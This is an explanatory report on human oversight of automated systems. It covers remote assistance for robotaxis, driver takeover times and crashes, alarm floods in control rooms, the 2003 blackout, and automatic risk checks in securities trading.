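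While a driverless car waits for a remote agent to reply, it keeps making its own decisions, and Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of requests before the reply arrives. The software can also reject the agent's answer or delay acting on it. In a 2024 Waymo video, a car waited to take the path an agent had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Under Baum and Laux's causal test, a remote agent is in the loop only if the car can't proceed without them. Agents at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, so they are in the loop for those manoeuvres. A Waymo agent is only an adviser if the car can settle the question alone, but is in the loop if the car waits for a reply before moving.

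### Remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, so small delays matter much more than in remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, of about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. A remote driver abroad would see the road with that delay, and each command would take about as long to reach the car, so the car would travel almost 7 metres, plus the distance covered while the driver reacts. In remote assistance, the extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the car is stationary and the agent takes several seconds to answer.

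Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can drive a car remotely. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Tesla describes this as a last resort that avoids waiting for someone to come and move the car. Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

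### What the companies disclosed

Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March 2026, compares the seven companies using their letters and later correspondence.

| Company | Remote driving | One-way latency | Where agents work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
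| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | United States |

The senator's report treats this variation as a serious risk and criticises Waymo for basing about half its agents in the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. The concern about licences is stronger because Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, and road rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies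 for staff in the United States.

Working conditions vary too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because its cars resolve most of them alone, and that publishing it would help competitors. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

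Staffing figures are a poor substitute for data on how often driverless cars receive remote help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working continuously could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or roughly one every three miles. The same staffing could also mean one answer every 300 miles, with agents idle most of the day.

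The fleet had since grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles by the end of November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves.

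### The Austin school bus

A remote agent's mistake can make a cautious car less safe. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such case. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

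The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas, but nobody was hurt.

The software correctly stopped and referred the uncertain case to a human agent, as a system that defers should, but the agent's wrong answer overrode its correct decision. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered. The agent may have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading, but the NTSB has not said why the agent made the mistake.

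Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain this mistake. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause. The car had already stopped for the bus, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them.

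The case also exposes a gap in the companies' assurances that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. If an agent proposes a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But if the software requests help because it is uncertain whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. The law can also forbid driving past the bus when the lane beside it is clear, so a check that prevents collisions may not catch a wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't explained how Waymo's software handled the agent's reply, but the software plainly didn't reject it.

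A safer design would make it harder for a remote agent to release a stopped car than to keep it waiting, because wrongly holding the car causes a short delay, while wrongly releasing it could kill a child. The car could require a second agent to agree before it passes, although two people looking at the same unclear video might make the same mistake.

Waymo had already recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 over a different fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, explains that some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because they calculated that they might be blocking it. Waymo finished updating the software on November 17, 2025. The update corrected how cars weighed blocking a bus against staying put, but evidently didn't stop one from acting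 on an agent's wrong answer two months later.

The regulator opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 incidents. These counts don't show how many incidents involved a remote agent, so they don't establish how much the remedy depends on better bus detection or better answers from staff.

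The NTSB released its preliminary account in March 2026, before determining a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also notes that Waymo refused the school district's request to stop operating during school-bus hours. A ban on driving during those hours, enforced outside the driving software, would have been a hard constraint that didn't depend on the software or an agent recognising a bus.

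### The San Francisco blackout

An agent answered wrongly in Austin, but in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, the problem was that agents couldn't answer fast enough. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

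Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. The cars were designed to wait for a reply, so some stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

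The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. After more than 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself, and someone had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it is an upper limit on the number caused by the backlog.

The number of stops is also a poor measure of harm, since one car in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Waymo cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m.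 and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and believes that busy staff left many others unreported.

Emergency dispatchers trying to report cars stranded by the backlog called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the same surge in requests from cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

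Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog, but waiting at an intersection was part of the cars' design. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe condition without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith questions whether pausing in a live traffic lane counts as a safe condition. He says a car that pauses there when a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at level 3.

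### How the queue grows

Whether a team can keep up depends on its utilisation, which is the rate at which requests arrive divided by the rate at which the whole team can answer them. If *r* requests arrive each minute, and *n* agents each answer *m* a minute,

utilisation = *r* / (*n* × *m*)

When requests for remote assistance exceed the operators' capacity, the queue grows until the surge ends. The backlog shrinks once demand falls below capacity, but slowly if there is little spare capacity.

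The following figures are assumptions, except for the number of agents. If 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 40 a minute, so utilisation is 29 percent and cars seldom wait. If a power cut in one city causes 600 cars there to send requests within two minutes, while the rest of the fleet keeps sending 40 a minute, the total rises to 340 a minute and utilisation to 243 percent.

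| Minutes since the surge began | Requests received | Requests answered | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 140 | 200 |
| 2 | 680 | 280 | 400 |
| 4 | 760 | 560 | 200 |
| 6 | 840 | 840 | 0 |

After two minutes, 400 cars are waiting. If agents answer requests in order, the last of them waits almost three minutes. About 250 cars wait longer than two minutes, including some that send requests after the surge has ended and may be in cities where the lights are still working.

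Daily averages would hide this, because the extra 600 requests raise average utilisation over the day only from 28.6 to 28.9 percent, and the ratio of cars to agents doesn't change. A planner who assumed that cars request help independently would also miss the danger. Independent requests averaging 40 a minute would rarely exceed 110 in any two minutes, but the blackout produces 680 because the cars all meet the same problem at once. An earthquake or a faulty software update might have the same effect.

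The real surge was probably less sudden, since the blackout had lasted for hours before requests overwhelmed the agents. A small excess can create as large a backlog if it lasts. At 150 requests a minute, just above the team's capacity, the backlog would reach 600 after an hour, and a new request would wait more than four minutes. Stopped cars can also add to the queue by blocking others, which then ask for help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams and suggests that agents may need to free particular cars first. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they could help cars stuck in a jam before the one at the front.

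### Managing a surge

Hiring enough agents for the worst minute would be expensive. In the example, avoiding any backlog would take 170 agents, who would be busy only 12 percent of the time on an ordinary day. Zoox instead monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This helps if demand rises gradually, but suspending rides doesn't immediately remove the cars already on the streets. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

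Waymo's main changes reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. It now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. One decision can then replace hundreds of separate answers, but a wrongly marked area or a flaw in the rule for crossing dark signals affects every car there at once. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early deployment, so removing some of them also means trusting the software more. Its record of more than 7,000 crossings gives some support for that trust, although it doesn't include how many of them an agent had confirmed.

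Companies can also change what a car does when nobody answers its request for help. Aurora says that its truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. In the blackout, cars that still had a connection but got no answer stayed where they were. If cars treated a late answer like a lost connection, agents would have a time limit, and some cars would leave the intersection when it ran out. This would work less well in a citywide emergency, when hundreds of cars might be looking for somewhere to stop on the same congested streets.

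## Monitoring with the power to intervene: drivers and control rooms

A remote agent responds when the car alerts them, but a driver supervising a car that steers itself often has to spot the problem without an alert, while the car continues at full speed. Operators in power grid and refinery control rooms do a similar job with more screens. These drivers and operators are on the loop, and their power to intervene helps only if they can use it in time.

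### Four steps and a deadline

To intervene, a person has to notice a sign of trouble, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act. This works only if the four steps together take less time than the time budget *T*:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles an hour, and a stopped lorry blocks the lane ahead. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment at TU Delft, drivers got a takeover request seven seconds before they would have reached the obstacle. At our car's speed, seven seconds is 210 metres. The driver can't use all of that time, because the car also needs room to stop. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second each second, so stopping takes 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres. That leaves 154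 metres in which to start braking, so *T* is 5.1 seconds.

To find out how much of this drivers use, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, nearly all done in simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from the takeover request, or the start of the hazard, to their first braking, steering or button press, so the figure covers all four steps. The table applies the study's averages to the lorry, except in the first row, which uses a figure that Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

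| Situation | Average takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Room left after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' reports | 1.14 s | 34 m | 120 m |
| Urgent situations | 2.25 s | 68 m | 86 m |
| No handheld device | 2.54 s | 76 m | 78 m |
| All 129 studies | 2.72 s | 82 m | 72 m |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s | 108 m | 45 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 119 m | 35 m |

The car stops in time in every row, but these are averages, and Liang and colleagues point out that some drivers take far longer. A driver who needs six seconds covers 180 metres before braking and hits the lorry at more than 70 kilometres an hour.

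Drivers also take over more slowly when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger time budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover, probably because people who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. Some of the slower figures therefore overstate how long drivers need. Repeated testing, on the other hand, makes drivers look too fast. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, and people responded about a second sooner at their second takeover, whereas a real emergency may be a driver's first.

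One review cited by Zhang and colleagues judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and another considered ten seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed time suits every driver. Drivers may also mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm because they see nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, though they acknowledge that this needs more research.

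Some cars give far less warning than any of these proposals. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. A driver who relied on those requests would have almost no chance of responding in time.

### Who has to watch

The engineering body SAE defines levels of driving automation, which determine whether the driver may wait for a warning. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and respond to anything the car misses. At level 3, the car monitors the road within set conditions, and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. At levels 4 and 5, nobody inside has to watch or respond.

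A level 2 driver who is watching the road may see the lorry long before any alert, which gives them a larger time budget than a driver who waits for a sound. Drivers often step in unprompted. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and examined 6,206 in which the car was simply keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the system disengaged. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more sharply than a model of human driving predicted.

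The danger didn't end as soon as the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When there was braking, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Measuring takeover time only up to the first touch of the pedal therefore leaves out some of the risk.

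The recordings came from people using openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install in their own cars, so these drivers may be more attentive than most. A collection of takeovers also leaves out times when a driver should have taken over but didn't.

### The Tempe crash

One such failure killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. Uber was testing its own driving system in a Volvo with one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB found that the system detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

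The car had approached at 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres per second, and hard braking from that speed takes about 25 metres. An operator who saw the pedestrian when the sensors did would have had roughly 4.3 seconds to start braking, well above the 2.72-second average. A person might have seen her a little later in the dark, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator took nearly all the available time to notice her.

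Uber's design made that lapse more dangerous. The system detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it not to brake if that would only reduce the impact, so the operator had to respond when few people could have done anything. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

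The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had earlier removed a second operator from its test cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but the company rarely reviewed its operators' behavior. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available again.

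### Tesla's driver assistance

Uber employed its operator to watch the road, whereas Tesla's driver assistance relies on millions of ordinary drivers to do so. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the regulator NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes that initially allegedly involved the use of Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died.

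For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82 percent of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Most of these drivers, like Uber's operator, seem not to have noticed the hazard in time.

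Another 55 crashes suggest that drivers misunderstood the system. The driver appeared to have accidentally switched off automatic steering by turning the wheel too hard, while cruise control kept the car at speed. Of the 55 cars, 43 crashed within five seconds. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed automatically. Tesla's system resisted the driver's input and then switched off, which gave drivers a reason not to steer.

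These were all crashes, so they can't show how often drivers intervened successfully or whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the crash rate uncertain. But there was good support for its narrower finding that Autopilot did a lot of the driving and did too little to keep the driver involved.

Tesla recalled the system in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings and controls. By January 2026, it had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 affected cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That count doesn't measure whether the update works, and NHTSA opened a separate query into whether the remedy was adequate.

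The newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which handles more of the journey but still requires a driver to watch. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is the third concurrent FSD investigation.

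In another investigation, opened in October 2025, NHTSA was examining 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, such as by running red lights, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Those reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In June 2026, NHTSA opened a special investigation after a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The investigation was one of nearly 50 such investigations into Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

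### Checking that the driver is watching

The drivers in NHTSA's Autopilot analysis had passed Tesla's attention checks before they crashed. Those checks mainly sensed force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better check. In 2022, the American motoring association AAA compared both types of system on a highway and found that cameras led to earlier warnings for distracted drivers, although its testers could fool either one.

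Drivers also learn how to satisfy the checks. In a study published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Over the weeks they responded faster, so fewer warnings escalated, but they also spent more time disengaged from driving. The warnings changed drivers' behavior, but it is less clear that they made anyone better at supervising the car.

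Drivers can fail to intervene even when they appear attentive. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes before it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still crashed while looking at the object. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it. They had noticed the hazard but understood too late that they had to act, so a camera tracking their eyes would not have detected a problem.

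Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request, although few studies made the comparison. A car moving at 30 metres per second covers 42 metres in that time. Adding a sound or vibration is cheap, but it helps only when the car detects that it needs the driver, which FSD often failed to do in the low-visibility crashes.

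### Cars with no controls to take over

In 2026, American regulators moved towards allowing cars in which nobody on board can take over. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that federal standards never explicitly required a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The standards do require a brake that a person can operate by hand or foot, but in June NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles that no human is ever meant to drive. These vehicles would still have to meet the same stopping distances, and the existing rules would still apply to cars with manual controls (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

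On July 30, while that proposal was still pending, the agency cleared Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years, but it still needed state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). On September 3, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the basis for Tesla's certification that the cars met all applicable federal standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

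Without controls, the occupant can no longer act as a supervisor. In an emergency, this probably reduces safety only slightly, because a passenger who is reading or asleep would seldom get through the four steps in five seconds, and one who grabbed the wheel in alarm could make things worse. Removing the controls also prevents designers from leaving a problem to the passenger 1.2 seconds before impact.

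Losing manual controls matters more when there is plenty of time to use them. If a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco, a firefighter might be able to drive it out of the way if it has a steering wheel, but a Cybercab has none. Morrison has called on companies to stop their vehicles interfering with emergency crews, and argues that crews don't bring extra people to move cars. That is a good reason not to rely on firefighters routinely, but manual controls may still be useful as a backup.

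NHTSA is also developing tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road, which it hopes to complete before President Trump's term ends. Until then, the braking standard can show that a car without a brake pedal stops quickly once its software commands it to, but not that the software will give the command when a child steps into the road.

### Alarm floods

A driver watches one road, whereas a control-room operator may be responsible for thousands of valves, pumps or power lines. Nobody can look at all of them, so software raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. This works well for one fault at a time, but in a serious disturbance one failure can push hundreds of readings past their limits within minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and the alarm for the original failure may be in the middle of the list.

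At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in July 1994. Even if they had divided the alarms perfectly, they would have had less than five seconds for each. British safety investigators found that there were too many alarms and that designers had prioritized them poorly.

Two industry documents now set the usual targets. EEMUA 191 is guidance from a British association of companies that run industrial plants, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard for managing alarms. These are their approximate benchmarks for a single operator:

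| Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 every 10 minutes on average | Very likely to be acceptable |
| About 1 every 5 minutes on average | About the most an operator can manage |
| More than 10 in any 10 minutes | An alarm flood |

The flood threshold makes sense given how long alarms take to handle. If an operator needs a minute to understand and handle each alarm, ten alarms in ten minutes take up all of the operator's time, and an eleventh has to wait. Some alarms take much longer, so an operator can fall behind even when the alarm rate is below the threshold. Averages can also hide floods, as they can hide surges in remote assistance. A plant with 100 alarms a day meets the long-term target even if 60 of them arrive within ten minutes.

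Plants reduce alarm floods mostly by changing the alarm system in advance. Engineers delete alarms that require no action, combine alarms that share a cause, and suppress those that are meaningless in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has switched off. However, a rule that hides 200 irrelevant alarms might also hide a relevant one.

### The 2003 blackout

Operators can recognise an alarm flood but may not notice that their alarms have stopped working. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at 2:14 p.m. without its control-room operators knowing. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated that day's blackout found that three of the company's high-voltage lines failed between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m. after touching overgrown trees, and that operators received no alarm for any of them.

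Neighbouring grid operators phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no confirmation on their own screens. Technical staff restarted a failed server shortly after 3 p.m. without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again. At the regional coordinator, which was supposed to provide a second view, a key analysis tool was not working for much of the afternoon. At 4:05 p.m., another major line failed, and the failures soon spread faster than anyone could respond. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

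The operators had much more time to act than drivers do, with an hour between the first of the three line failures and the start of the cascade. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m. could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had the authority to do this, but for most of that hour they didn't know it was necessary. Even faster or better-trained operators would have needed a working source of information.

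The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, but that inference is sound only if something else confirms that the alarm system is running. A common solution is a heartbeat signal, which the software sends at regular intervals to a separate device that raises its own alarm if the signal stops. American reliability standards now require grid operators to have an independent check of this kind on their alarm software. The phone calls were also a useful independent source, and the operators would have given them more weight under a rule that staff must investigate when a neighbour's readings contradict their own.

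### AI in grid control rooms

AI now gives grid operators another source of information to depend on. Britain's national grid operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar power, developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix, to help judge how much backup generation to hold ready. In July 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, was about to pilot software called Genie. Genie uses generative AI to read reports of planned equipment outages and help engineers analyse their effects. CAISO's staff had been searching through these reports by hand, sometimes hundreds at a time.

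In both cases, the AI informs a decision and a person makes it. An operator can reject a forecast and order more reserves, or read the original outage report. These tools rank low on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with much less autonomy than a Tesla. Grid operators have long given more control to conventional software, which adjusts power stations' output every few seconds and which they can suspend. Protective relays automatically disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, which leaves nobody time to veto them.

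An operator needs a second estimate of solar output to check a forecast. An AI summary of outage reports creates a subtler version of the Ohio problem. If it omits one outage out of 300, the list still looks complete, and the operator has no reason to open the missing report. Automatically comparing the AI's list with the number of reports received could reveal the gap.

### What people catch that rules miss

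The main argument for keeping human supervisors, even though they can miss hazards that are visible for ten seconds, is that designers can write rules only for situations they have thought of. A person can recognise that something makes no sense, draw on knowledge from outside the system and improvise. Aviation has some of the clearest examples because its investigators also examine emergencies that end well.

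On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its sensor units began sending false data. The flight computers calculated that the nose was dangerously high and pushed it down. The plane fell 650 feet before the captain regained control, and it later pitched down again. Australian investigators found that more than 100 people were injured, but the crew landed safely and everyone survived. The computers were following a rule designed to prevent a stall, and Airbus had not foreseen that this pattern of bad data could trigger it.

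Two years later, an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart minutes after leaving Singapore and damaged systems throughout the aircraft. The crew faced an alarm flood, in which fault messages arrived faster than they could be dealt with. The crew took about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures, and some of the prescribed actions needed judgement because so many systems had failed at once. All 469 people on board survived. Five experienced pilots happened to be in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because two were there to carry out checks.

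Both flight crews noticed the problem almost immediately, because one plane dived suddenly and the other had an engine explode. They also had time to respond, since the A330 was seven miles up and the A380 could keep flying while its crew worked out what had failed. Their controls still worked, and they had years of practice flying by hand. Uber's lone operator had only a few seconds and heard nothing to warn of the hazard until it was too late. An attentive person could still have prevented that crash, but Uber had done little to help its operator stay alert.

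Successful interventions on the road are much harder to count. A driver who brakes in time usually leaves no accident report, and Wang and Zhou's recordings can't show how many takeovers prevented a crash. Investigations of failures therefore make monitoring look worse than it is. Famous rescues make it look better than it is, because they don't show how many other crews would have lost the aircraft in the same emergency.

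The defence is also weakest in unforeseen situations, where designers need it most, because people take longest to understand and decide when they have no procedure to follow. The A380's crew could spend 50 minutes doing this. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second has about five seconds, and in the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the final collapse took less than a minute.

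## Hard constraints in financial markets

Trading software can lose large sums before its supervisors work out what has gone wrong. Securities markets therefore rely heavily on hard constraints, which brokers and exchanges apply at several points between an algorithm's decision and a completed trade.

### From the algorithm to the exchange

Suppose an investment fund asks its broker to sell 200,000 shares that trade at $50, a $10 million order. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the broker's algorithm divides this "parent" order into 400 "child" orders of 500 shares and sends them out over the day. Automatic checks apply to both the parent order and the child orders.

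The simplest checks limit an order's size and price. A maximum order value of $20 million would let the fund's order through but stop it if someone typed an extra zero. A price collar rejects orders too far from the current price, such as an offer to sell at $5. The broker also needs to compare the child orders with the parent order. If a fault makes the algorithm send 4,000 child orders of $25,000 each, every one would pass the size check, and only a running total would show that the broker is selling 2 million shares for a client who wanted to sell 200,000.

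A capital threshold limits the total exposure from all of a customer's orders, or all of the firm's. It should include orders that have not yet traded, because otherwise a firm could send far more orders than it can afford before the first trades are reported. A message limit restricts how many orders, changes and cancellations the software can send in a given period. An execution throttle disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff switches it back on.

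The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires American brokers to apply several of these checks. They must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, that fall outside appropriate price or size limits, or that look like duplicates. The rule gives no dollar amounts, so each broker chooses its own. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so a customer who trades through its connection can't loosen them.

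A trading firm's last resort is a kill switch, which cancels its waiting orders and blocks new ones. The switch is a hard constraint if software triggers it at a preset loss. If a person has to press it, that person is on the loop and has to notice the problem in time. Neither kind reverses completed trades, so a firm that was buying one share and selling another to balance the risk may be left with only one of the two trades complete.

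### Price bands and market-wide halts

An order that passes the broker's checks can still run into a limit at the exchange. In the United States, the LULD Plan, short for Limit Up/Limit Down, prevents trades in a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For shares that closed above $3 the day before, the band is 5 percent for those in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 and 10 percent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. The 5 percent bands double to 10 percent in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

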